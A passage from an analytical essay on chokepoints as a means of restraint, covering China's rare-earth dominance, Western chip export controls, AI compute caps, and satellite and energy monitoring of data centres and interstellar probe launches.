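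This leaves out the higher running costs and the years before the plants open, so the true threshold is higher. A reasonable buyer could have thought the risk too small to worry about before 2010, but that was much harder to believe after April 2025.

Using the chokepoint raises $p$, and any alternatives outsiders then build reduce what the next cut-off can achieve. A threat is therefore worth most before the holder carries it out, while outsiders still depend on the supply and have not yet paid for an alternative. Even announcing restrictions uses up some of that value. China suspended its October 2025 rules before most of them took effect, but importing countries now have to plan for their return. According to the IEA, advanced economies' public funding commitments for all critical minerals reached about $65 billion in 2025, more than four times the 2023 figure, although governments have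 spent much less than they have promised.

Buyers can also afford a more expensive source. The IEA calculates that a tripling of rare-earth prices would add only 0.1 per cent to the cost of a car. When an input makes up so little of a product's cost, whoever controls it has a lot of power over manufacturers in the short term, but they have good reason to pay several times as much for a safer supply later.

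A holder who wants restraint has to use the chokepoint or threaten to use it, but enforcing a ban starts the process that will eventually end the chokepoint.

### Did this happen with rare earths?

Rare earths seem to be a counterexample to the erosion of material monopolies. Fourteen years after China cut exports to Japan, it still did 91 per cent of the refining, and its share of sintered magnet production had risen from about 50 per cent in 2005 to 94 per cent. Japan's share fell from nearly half in 2005 to about 5 per cent in 2024. China's share has clearly eroded only in mining, where it fell from about 97 to about 60 per cent, although the two figures cover slightly different sets of metals.

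One explanation is that a replacement would benefit people other than those who have to pay for it. A cut-off hurts thousands of manufacturers, but a new refinery earns only the market price, which collapsed after 2011. Molycorp, which had restarted the Mountain Pass mine in California, went bankrupt in 2015, and the mine's next owner, MP Materials, spent years sending its output to China for refining. Ending the quotas helped manufacturers but also brought back the cheap supply that new producers could not match. While the quotas lasted, rare earths were cheaper inside China than outside, which gave magnet makers a reason to move there and take their skills with them.

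A holder that briefly cuts off supply and then sells cheaply can therefore end up stronger. This strengthens the case for enforcing only one narrow ban, because a rival supplier could hardly survive while the holder sold cheaply to everyone else.

The response since 2025 addresses the problem that ruined Molycorp. The US Department of Defense has guaranteed MP Materials at least $110 per kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium products for ten years, so a fall in the Chinese price can't bankrupt it in the same way. The company received $8.1 million under this guarantee in the third quarter of 2026. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, cites a warning from Oxford Economics that such policies could make supplies outside China permanently more expensive. Even a more expensive supply, however, is enough to weaken a chokepoint.

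The share of refining held by China, the top refiner, has started to fall. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) puts it at 85 per cent in 2025, down from over 90 per cent in 2023, and projects 70 per cent by 2035 if planned projects open on time. The 2025 licences can't explain much of the fall so far, because it came from new American projects and higher output in Malaysia that companies had mostly planned before the licences. New mines take about eight years on average, so most of the response to the licences should come in the 2030s.

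China's dominance in rare-earth magnets will probably take longer to erode. The IEA expects demand for magnet rare earths outside China to grow by half, to about 60,000 tonnes a year by 2035. If every existing and announced project outside China succeeded, mines would produce more than 50,000 tonnes a year and refineries somewhat less than 40,000, but magnet plants could use only about 18,000, or about 30 per cent of demand.

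China would have much less power with 70 per cent of refining than with 91 per cent. Clayton and colleagues use a formula to estimate how a cut-off affects prices. With the low elasticity they assume for finance, losing a supplier with 91 per cent of the market multiplies the price by about 22, while losing one with 70 per cent multiplies it by less than 5. With the higher elasticity they assume for ordinary goods, the multiples are only 1.6 and 1.3. The fivefold and sixfold price gaps seen in Europe suggest that rare earths fall between these two cases, at least in the short run.

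If the projections are right, China's hold on refining will last about 25 years from when China first used it in 2010, and its hold on magnets will last even longer. Germany replaced nitrates and the United States replaced rubber in far less time. A likely reason for the difference is that China has not yet cut off a major economy for more than a few months.

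## Leading-edge chip fabrication

The United States and its allies have kept the best chip-making machines out of China continuously since 2019, whereas China has restricted rare earths only in short bursts. Advanced chips are the largest current test of a chokepoint because the restriction has been sustained against a country that is rich, has plenty of engineers and badly wants what it is denied. After seven years, China still can't make the machines or match the best chips. But it can make enough mediocre chips to matter, and AI developers need fewer chips each year to achieve the same results.

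### From mirrors to AI chips

Chip factories use light to print patterns on silicon wafers, and shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. The best of the older DUV machines, called immersion machines, use 193-nanometre light and sharpen it with a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The newer EUV machines use 13.5-nanometre light.

This light is hard to make and steer. Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026) describes how an EUV machine releases droplets of molten tin into a chamber and hits each with two laser pulses. The first flattens the droplet, and the second turns it into a plasma that gives off the light. Glass would absorb the light, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. If one of these mirrors were as big as Germany, its bumps would be only millimetres high.

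Almost every step from the mirrors to the finished AI chip has one or a few dominant suppliers.

| Step | Dominant suppliers |
|---|---|
| Mirrors for EUV machines | Zeiss (Germany) |
| Lasers for the light source | Trumpf (Germany) |
| Light source | Cymer (United States), which ASML owns |
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker |
| Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer | Several Japanese companies |
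| Fabrication of the most advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan), followed by Samsung (South Korea) |
| High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), followed by Micron (United States) |
| AI chip design | Nvidia (United States) |

ASML builds each machine from more than 100,000 components and buys from over 5,000 companies, but is especially close to its largest suppliers. It owns 24.9 per cent of its mirror supplier, and a vice-chairman of Trumpf has described ASML and Trumpf as "virtually merged".

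Holders need to control only one essential link in the supply chain to stop chip production, but an outsider has to replace every link they might cut. If the outsider works on all of them at once, the whole effort takes as long as the slowest replacement.

EUV machines are a chokepoint for the best chips, but China can make AI chips without them. A factory can print fine patterns with an immersion machine by exposing the same layer several times, which takes more steps and ruins more chips. Works in Progress estimates that making a five-nanometre chip this way might take as many as a hundred steps. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses immersion machines to make Huawei processors that can run modern AI models. According to the research group Epoch AI, SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224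 million. Epoch expects TSMC to keep this roughly twofold advantage through 2030.

### Why copying is slow

An American consortium started work on EUV in 1997. The industry had spent more than $20 billion on it by 2014, but it became a commercial success only in 2018. Nikon, which had once been ahead of ASML, gave up on EUV during that time.

Much of what ASML learned is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work and can't fully write down. For example, vaporised tin builds up on the mirror that collects the light and gradually ruins it. Engineers from ASML and TSMC, whose goal was to process 500 wafers a day for a month, together redesigned the droplet generator and the way the laser hits the tin. They eventually got the same amount of light from droplets half the size, which left less debris and made the mirrors last longer. A rival that stole the final drawings would learn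 the size of the droplets, but it would still have to learn how to keep the machine running, and it would need a chipmaker willing to put up with bad machines in the meantime.

An ASML engineer told the founder of Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, a Chinese competitor, that the Chinese company could not copy ASML's products even with the blueprints. But engineers can take their knowledge to a new employer. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in China. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025) summarises the report, which described signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) for foreign-trained experts. Reuters' sources thought the project would have been nearly impossible without the former ASML engineers.

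Estimates of how long a rival will take may be wrong, as when General Groves overestimated how long the Soviet Union would need to build an atomic bomb. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a bomb only has to work once, while a lithography machine has to print thousands of nearly perfect wafers at a reasonable cost.

### Seven years of controls

The American controls began with Huawei and widened to China's whole chip industry three years later, as Lee (2026), in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, recounts. These were the main steps:

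| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The United States puts Huawei on its Entity List, so American companies need a licence to supply it. The Netherlands blocks exports of EUV machines to China. |
| 2020 | The United States bars foreign factories from using American technology to make Huawei's chips, which cuts Huawei off from TSMC. It also puts SMIC on the Entity List. |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make advanced chips. |
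| October 2023 | It extends the rules to weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for China to stay within the limits. |
| 2023–2024 | The Netherlands, under American pressure, restricts the more advanced immersion machines. |
| December 2024 | The United States restricts sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. |
| December 2025 | President Trump says he will allow sales of Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind its Blackwell chips. |
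| April 2026 | Members of Congress introduce the MATCH Act. |

The H200 decision greatly loosened the formal controls. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that buying three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own industry could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. But the Chinese government didn't want its companies to depend on Nvidia. Tom's Hardware reports that the government told them to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad, and that Nvidia considers itself "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s there.

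Selling cheaply protected China's chokepoint on rare earths because private manufacturers bought from the cheapest supplier. The strategy works much less well when the outsider's government tells companies to buy domestic products even if they are worse.

The MATCH Act would tighten the controls again by restricting sales and servicing of immersion machines and other chip-making tools in China. It would give allies 150 days to bring their own rules into line. Negotiators have softened the proposed servicing ban, so companies such as ASML could service restricted machines with American permission. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that supporters needed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Two other bills would go with it. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least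 18 months, and the other would require companies to track advanced chips after export.

ASML expects to earn about 20 per cent of its revenue in China this year, so the allies would bear much of the cost. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 30 November, ministers from Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch objections to the bill. The European Union's trade commissioner said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

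The most interesting objection to the bill is that it could help China. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field, estimates that about 350 advanced ASML machines, worth more than $25 billion, are running in China. ASML services them under contract. If it had to stop, Chinese engineers could take the machines apart and collect the operating data that ASML uses to improve its designs. The engineer also thinks that continued sales keep Chinese competitors out of the market. Even Nikon, whose immersion machines are just as good as ASML's, can't get them into advanced factories.

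The comparison with Nikon is weaker than it looks, because the Chinese government can order factories to use domestic machines, and nobody can order them to use Nikon's. The point about servicing is stronger, because the holders can withdraw it only once. The effect of withdrawing it depends on whether the machines would break down before Chinese engineers learned to maintain them. The softened bill lets American officials put off deciding whether to do so.

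### Where the hold has weakened

China finished its EUV prototype in early 2025, according to the Reuters report. The machine used parts from older ASML systems and restricted components from Nikon and Canon. It produced EUV light but had not made any working chips. The government was aiming for chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. The biggest difficulty was getting mirrors and other optics as precise as those from Zeiss.

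Van Gerven (2025) was unimpressed, arguing in *China's EUV "breakthrough"* that hundreds of laboratories could produce EUV light if they tried, and that the Reuters report gave no details about the mirrors, the masks that carry the pattern or the stages that move the wafer.

So far, later news supports the sceptics. The prototype still hadn't produced chips by August 2026, according to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a separate EUV light source that it says is 90 per cent Chinese-made. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that it is three to five years from mass production. It produces 15 watts, while ASML's commercial machines use several hundred. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that experts doubt China can develop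 a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that the announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies that the controls are pointless.

China has made more progress with immersion machines. In July 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a Shanghai company had started producing them. ASML's shares fell by more than 7 per cent, according to China Daily's *US chip stocks slide on report of China's homegrown DUV lithography breakthrough* (2026). China Daily called this large-scale production, but James puts output at about five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. At that rate, China would need 70 years to replace its 350 ASML machines, or a little over six if output doubled every year. The new machines also have to work reliably in a factory, which engineers quoted by China Daily expect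 to take years.

Chips are easier to smuggle than the machines that make them. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs a lot of help from its maker, ASML, to install. This is one reason industry observers ridiculed the American suspicion in June 2026 that one had reached China. ASML categorically denied shipping any (Liu, 2026, *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*). A chip is small enough to carry in a pocket. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The senators were particularly interested in Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought from Nvidia. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that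 Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and that the Justice Department is also investigating. Chinese companies can also use chips without bringing them into China, by renting computing power from data centres abroad.

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek says its V4.1 Flash model already handles substantial traffic on Huawei's Ascend 950 AI chip. In a two-hour sample, the system typically began answering in about 0.28 seconds and then produced roughly 138 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for each request, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* relays a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek is preparing a large order of Huawei chips for a data centre of about one gigawatt, part of which could open in late 2027 or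 early 2028.

However, running a finished model is easier than training one. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI blames Huawei's immature software, and in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* it expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

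### What China still lacks

ASML was still the only maker of EUV machines in September 2026, according to Lee, and nothing since then suggests this has changed. A shortage of memory currently limits Huawei most. SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, estimated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But the processors also need high-bandwidth memory, a stack of chips that is very difficult to assemble and that Chinese companies have only just begun to make in volume.

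Huawei has been living off its stockpile. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls took effect, enough for one to two million AI chips. Epoch expects them to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips this year:

| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that Chinese companies can make | 750,000 |
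| Foreign high-bandwidth memory from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign memory that China is no longer supposed to be able to buy.

Epoch compares chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) with the same computing power on paper. Huawei's 1.5 million chips come to about 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia will make 5.9 million much more powerful chips, or about 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would make about 1 per cent as much as Nvidia in 2028. Smuggling ten times as much memory as China could supply that year would cost more than $40 billion and raise the figure only to about 11 per cent.

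These estimates involve a lot of guesswork about factory yields and future plans. They also compare theoretical computing power. Huawei would look better in a comparison of memory speed, but its current software keeps its chips from reaching their theoretical performance. The gap is so large that even big errors in the estimates would leave Huawei far behind.

The gap also shows in individual data centres. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) puts this at about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Horinger reached its present size in August 2026. The world's largest AI data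 centre was about that size two years earlier, according to Epoch's list of record holders.

Huawei's output, a few per cent of Nvidia's, is a poor basis for winning a race but might be enough for one project. Its entire production for 2026 would amount to about three-quarters of Colossus 2. If the Chinese government diverted every Ascend chip from other customers to one place, it could in principle build one of the most powerful AI data centres in the world. But half the chips would have slow memory, and Huawei's software might not be able to train a leading model on them. Still, denial has worked much better at keeping China behind than at keeping it below any particular level.

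### The compute needed keeps falling

Even a perfect embargo on chips would become less effective over time, because the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling, by a factor of 3 to 60 a year in the estimates Barnett cites. The range is wide partly because matching what another developer has already done is much easier than doing it first.

Suppose the holders cap every outsider at $C$ chips, and the forbidden project would need $N$ chips with today's methods. If the number needed falls by a factor of $r$ each year, the cap stops binding after

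$$t = \frac{\ln(N/C)}{\ln r}$$

years. For example, take a cap the size of Horinger and a dangerous AI system that would need ten times Colossus 2 to train. The project then needs about 140 times as much computing as the cap allows. At the slowest rate, a factor of 3 a year, the cap lasts about four and a half years. At a factor of 10 it lasts a little over two years, and at 60 about 14 months.

The holders could keep lowering the cap, but that would soon become unworkable. To keep the same margin of safety at the slowest rate, they would have to cut the cap from 81,000 H100-equivalents to about 330 in five years. Inspectors can find a data centre the size of Horinger in satellite pictures, but 330 chips would fit in one room and be much harder to find. Universities, hospitals and ordinary companies would also need more than 330 chips for harmless work.

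The fall in compute needs might slow under a strict cap. Researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which require chips, and recent progress came while the supply of chips was growing fast. A dangerous system must also need some minimum amount of computing, though nobody knows how much. If that minimum is high, a cap could remain effective for much longer.

On the other hand, a shortage of chips encourages developers to use them more efficiently. Epoch points out that Chinese companies have a strong incentive to do this. They also tend to publish the results. DeepSeek released the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's chips under a licence that lets anyone use it, and the same software supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Denying companies chips may therefore have made AI somewhat cheaper to run for everybody, including future outsiders.

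Falling compute needs undermine restraint much more than they threaten the leader in an ordinary race. The leader can use the same efficiency improvements and stay ahead by having more chips. But restraint requires keeping everyone below a fixed level of ability, and each improvement reduces the number of chips anyone needs to reach it.

### Restraint or a different leader?

The controls have almost certainly made China's AI industry smaller than it would otherwise be. They have not stopped anyone from building a particular kind of AI, and American politicians didn't design them to. At the December hearing, Scott complained about advanced chips going to China and was not worried about how many chips American companies had.

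The holders of this chokepoint have themselves been expanding AI computing capacity quickly. According to Epoch, the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It expects Nvidia's annual output to rise from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028.

The controls probably haven't reduced the world's supply of AI computing by much either. High-bandwidth memory is so scarce that even Nvidia is cutting the amount or speed of memory on its flagship chip for next year, so other buyers will take most of what China can't buy. The effect may be larger in the long run, because a Chinese industry with EUV machines would add a lot to world supply.

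The strongest argument for the controls as a means of restraint is that they could make it safer for the leaders to slow down. Carlsmith observes that a cautious developer can slow down on its own only while its lead lasts. If the holders had frozen their largest data centres at the size of Colossus 2 in late 2026, China would probably have needed more than two years to build one as big with its own chips. Horinger should have only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. DeepSeek's planned gigawatt site would have fewer than half a million if it got as much computing per megawatt as Horinger does now.

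That would be enough time for some safety research, provided the holders stopped too and falling compute needs didn't erase the lead first. So far, no government that controls part of the chip supply chain has capped the computing power of its own companies.

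## Large energy installations

A data centre's electricity supply is much easier to see from outside than its chips, and much harder for another country to cut off. The same is true of most projects that need a lot of energy. Energy makes a poor chokepoint because almost every country has some source of it, but it could help holders find out who is building what. It would help more with the largest AI data centres, which use as much power as a city, than with a probe that could start a settlement around another star, which might need only a few days' output from one power station.

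### Why energy is hard to deny

Energy passes the test of necessity because nothing runs without it, but it fails the test of concentrated supply. An embargo on oil or gas can hurt a whole economy, but a government can power a single project with domestic coal, hydropower, wind or solar energy. Supplying one gigawatt (GW) around the clock, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would take roughly 5 GW of solar panels plus batteries. The world now installs more than 100 times that much solar capacity every year.

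China makes over 80 per cent of the world's solar panels, so the equipment is closer to a chokepoint than the energy is. But panels last for decades, and an outsider who couldn't buy more could burn gas or coal instead.

AI developers already build where they can find spare energy. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes a data centre in a county that a Chinese government programme favours for its wind and solar power. According to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*, Inner Mongolia and Guizhou have added so much wind and solar capacity that they sometimes produce a surplus, which data centres can absorb. In Memphis, Tennessee, the AI company xAI brought its own gas turbines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that aerial photographs showed 35 turbines at xAI's Colossus site by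 April 2025, although the available permits covered only 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after residents complained.

A government can ration electricity within its borders by refusing permits and grid connections. This could help holders restrain their own companies, but it gives them no power over other countries.

### Why energy use is hard to hide

Chips turn almost all of their electricity into heat, and they soon fail if it stays in the building. One gigawatt of heat is as much as the midday sun delivers to a square kilometre of ground. Large data centres usually remove the heat through rows of chillers or cooling towers, whose fans are often big enough to count in satellite images.

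In space there is no air or water to carry heat away, so a machine has to radiate it. An ideal surface of area $A$ at temperature $T$ radiates

$$P = \sigma A T^4$$

where $\sigma$ is $5.67 \times 10^{-8}$ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. At 27°C, or 300 kelvin, that comes to about 460 watts per square metre. A machine using 1 GW would need a panel of about 1.1 square kilometres, radiating from both sides. A hotter panel could be smaller, but it would have to give off just as much heat. Infrared telescopes could see such a panel from far away, though it might not stand out at first. A dark asteroid one kilometre across, at Earth's distance from the sun, also gives off about 1 GW.

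### How analysts find data centres

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how it finds the sites in its public database of AI data centres. The search usually starts with a news report or company announcement that gives a rough location. Researchers then search satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory. For example, after reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Local permits often supply the exact address and the number of generators.

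To estimate a site's power, Epoch counts the cooling units and uses their type and size to work out how much heat each can remove:

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{cooling capacity per unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

IT power is the power available to computing hardware. The overhead accounts for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the model estimated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling capacity from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

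Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be twice or half the estimate. Epoch thinks its IT power figures are usually more accurate, with 80 per cent of them within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. This may be a little optimistic for new sites, because Epoch adjusted the model to fit some of the data it used for checking. The model's estimates can also be far off if someone misidentifies the equipment. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

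Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026, with 1.04 GW of IT power for Anthropic and Amazon. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has 0.95 GW, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has 0.82 GW. For comparison, San Diego uses about 0.8 GW on average. Microsoft's Wisconsin site should reach 2.3 GW in 2028. Each site's total demand is about 1.2 to 1.4 times its IT power, mainly because of cooling.

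Satellite images can also show whether a site is running. At Huawei's Horinger data centre, Epoch AI relied partly on water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured smears over the cooling fans. The smears appear because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments while the blades turn. Thermal cameras can measure heat directly. SatVu (2025), a British satellite company, published a heat image of a large bitcoin-mining site in Texas that distinguished the cooling systems and substations. SatVu also says that a newer satellite detected a Cuban refinery operating before anyone had publicly acknowledged its restart.

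Independent pictures are useful because developers' announcements can be wrong. In April 2025, a company building a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this claim with a picture taken less than three weeks earlier, which showed unfinished foundations.

Large data centres can also usually be detected well before they open. Most take 18 to 30 months from the first plans to opening, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and satellites can track the work once land clearing begins. Converting an existing building leaves much less time for detection. xAI got Colossus running in about four months by putting it in an old factory.

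### What the pictures miss

A building's power use reveals little about its purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because data centres run constantly, but it expresses doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centres from others. Electricity records are also ambiguous. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of ways to enforce AI agreements, points out that bitcoin mines and some factories also use power at a steady rate day and night. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10 GW.

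Power is also an imprecise measure of computing capacity. Horinger and Alibaba's Zhangbei site each have about 170 MW of IT power, but Horinger has two and a half times as much computing capacity. An agreement that limited megawatts would still let developers add computing capacity by installing better chips.

Small sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW but may fail below that. The evidence is thin, because it comes from a single program that found every site above 10 MW and missed the four below, and intelligence agencies may do better. But even sites larger than this can go unnoticed. Epoch AI's database often misses sites below 100 MW, and Epoch estimates that it covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 30 to 79 per cent. A project spread over many modest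 sites, or placed among ordinary factories, could therefore use a lot of power without being noticed.

This makes remote observation more useful for deciding where to inspect than for proving that nothing is there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining satellite and aerial pictures with visits to suspect sites. Satellite pictures can be taken without a country's permission, but inspectors need permission to visit sites or read electricity records. The search would also be easier if holders tracked every new chip from the factory, because they would then have to find the existing hidden chips only once.

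The search gets harder as AI needs less power. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, while Epoch AI finds that the record for power has doubled every ten months, which implies that computing per watt has doubled roughly every two years. Better algorithms also cut the computing needed for a given capability by at least a factor of three a year, according to the estimates Barnett cites. If both trends continued, a project that needs 1 GW today would need 10 MW in a little over three years.

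### The energy to launch a probe

After AGI, the irreversible act that most worries advocates of a long reflection might be sending self-copying probes to other stars. The minimum energy for a launch is the probe's kinetic energy,

$$E = (\gamma - 1)mc^2, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

where $m$ is the probe's mass, $v$ is its speed and $c$ is the speed of light. For a 1 kg probe and a perfectly efficient launcher, this gives:

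| Speed, as a share of light speed | Energy | Time for a 1 GW power plant to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.25 GWh | 75 minutes |
| 10% | 126 GWh | 5 days |
| 50% | 3,900 GWh | 160 days |
| 99% | 152,000 GWh | 17 years |

The total energy needed is small at low speeds. In a year, a 1 GW plant could supply enough energy for about 70 of these probes at 10 per cent of light speed, and if they can copy themselves, one success may be enough. A 1,000-tonne ship at the same speed would need a million times as much energy as one probe, or about 450 exajoules. That is about nine months of the world's energy use, which is around 600 exajoules a year.

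A slower probe takes less energy to launch, but a faster one can overtake it. The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, so a probe travelling at 1 per cent of light speed would take 420 years to get there. Anyone who noticed the launch could wait 300 years, send a probe at 10 per cent, and still arrive first. A limit that permitted only slow launches might therefore protect a long reflection fairly well, at least for the nearest stars and for a few centuries.

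Real launchers would also be less efficient. A laser could push a probe by bouncing light off a sail, but most of the energy stays in the reflected light. Even with a perfect laser and mirror, reaching 10 per cent of light speed this way takes about ten times the probe's kinetic energy, or 55 days of a 1 GW beam.

The optics would be harder to hide than the power plant. A 1 GW beam would have to keep pushing a 1 kg probe until it was about 450 times as far away as the sun. To keep near-infrared light on a sail 100 metres wide at that range, the builder would need a lens or an array of lasers about 1,600 km across. With 100 GW, the push would take about half a day and the lens or array could be 16 km across. A limit on power would therefore force the builder to use larger optics, which someone might notice.

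An electromagnetic gun has a similar problem. At 100,000 times the acceleration of Earth's gravity, reaching 10 per cent of light speed would take about 30 seconds and a track longer than the distance to the Moon. The gun would use about 15 terawatts during the launch, which is most of the world's current rate of energy use. The builder could spend days beforehand storing energy from a modest power plant, so the plant might look ordinary even though the gun would be conspicuous. Heat is also a less reliable sign of a launcher than of a data centre, because much of the energy leaves with the probe.

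### Armstrong and Sandberg's probes

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out what it would take to send self-copying probes to every galaxy that humanity could reach. Their most energy-intensive plan needs about six hours of the sun's output, including losses in collecting the energy and launching the probes.

The part that copies itself, the replicator, weighs 30 grams in their main design. But it has to slow down when it arrives, and a rocket that can stop a very fast probe is far heavier than the replicator. This is their comparison of four ways to brake, converted into terawatt-hours (TWh):

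| Braking rocket | Mass at launch | Speed, as a share of light speed | Kinetic energy of one probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 135,000 TWh |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 250,000 TWh |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 760 TWh |
| None, for very distant galaxies | 1 kg | 99% | 152 TWh |

The world uses about 167,000 TWh of energy a year, so one fission probe would take about ten months of the world's energy use and one fusion probe about a year and a half. The estimates also assume a launcher that wastes half its energy, which doubles these figures. The antimatter probe needs much less, but only because the estimate assumes that a factory can turn energy into antimatter without loss. Physicists have so far made only billionths of a gram of antimatter.

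Probes without rockets can stop because the expansion of the universe gradually slows them relative to the galaxies around them. This doesn't work for nearby stars, so a 1 kg probe sent to one would have to brake some other way.

At 10 per cent of light speed, their rocket formula gives a fission rocket a starting mass only about 12.5 times that of its replicator, compared with about a million times at 50 per cent. At the lower speed, a 30-gram replicator would need a probe of less than 400 grams. A fission reactor can't be that small, since a chain reaction takes kilograms of fuel, but even a 100 kg probe would need only 17 months of a 1 GW plant's output.

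The replicator's mass matters most here, and nobody knows what it would be. Armstrong and Sandberg chose 30 grams by comparison with nature, where a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a detailed design published in 1980. A replicator that heavy, braking from 10 per cent of light speed with a fission rocket, would need nearly as much energy as the world now uses in five years. An energy limit would easily catch it, but would probably miss a 30-gram replicator.

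Sending probes to every reachable galaxy would be far more conspicuous than sending one to a nearby star. Even the least energy-intensive version would use as much energy as the world now uses in 150 million years. *Eternity in Six Hours* proposes getting this energy by dismantling Mercury over 31 years and turning it into solar collectors around the sun. The plan starts with only one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, which would produce about 3 GW at the paper's assumed efficiency. Monitors who waited for a large energy signal would miss the best time to intervene, because the collectors would by then be producing more collectors.

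### Which projects a limit would catch

An energy limit would cover ships of hundreds of tonnes, heavy probes at half the speed of light, and launches to large numbers of galaxies. It would also cover today's largest AI data centres, though perhaps not an equally capable system built a few years later. It would not cover small, slow probes or dangerous technologies that need little power, such as the centrifuge plants that Kemp studied.

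Lowering the limit doesn't solve this. A 1 kg probe at 10 per cent of light speed needs an average of only 14 MW if its builder collects the energy over a year. Thousands of factories use more than that, including nearly every aluminium smelter, so inspectors would have to find out what each one was doing.

Accurate meters would help, but only where inspectors have access. An analyst working from outside, whose estimates are often wrong by 20 or 30 per cent, could not tell if a 1 GW site diverted a tenth of its power, which over a year would be enough for seven of the same probes. With meters accurate to 1 per cent, a site could divert at most 10 MW unnoticed. Over a year, that is too little for one such probe but enough for 70 at 1 per cent of light speed.

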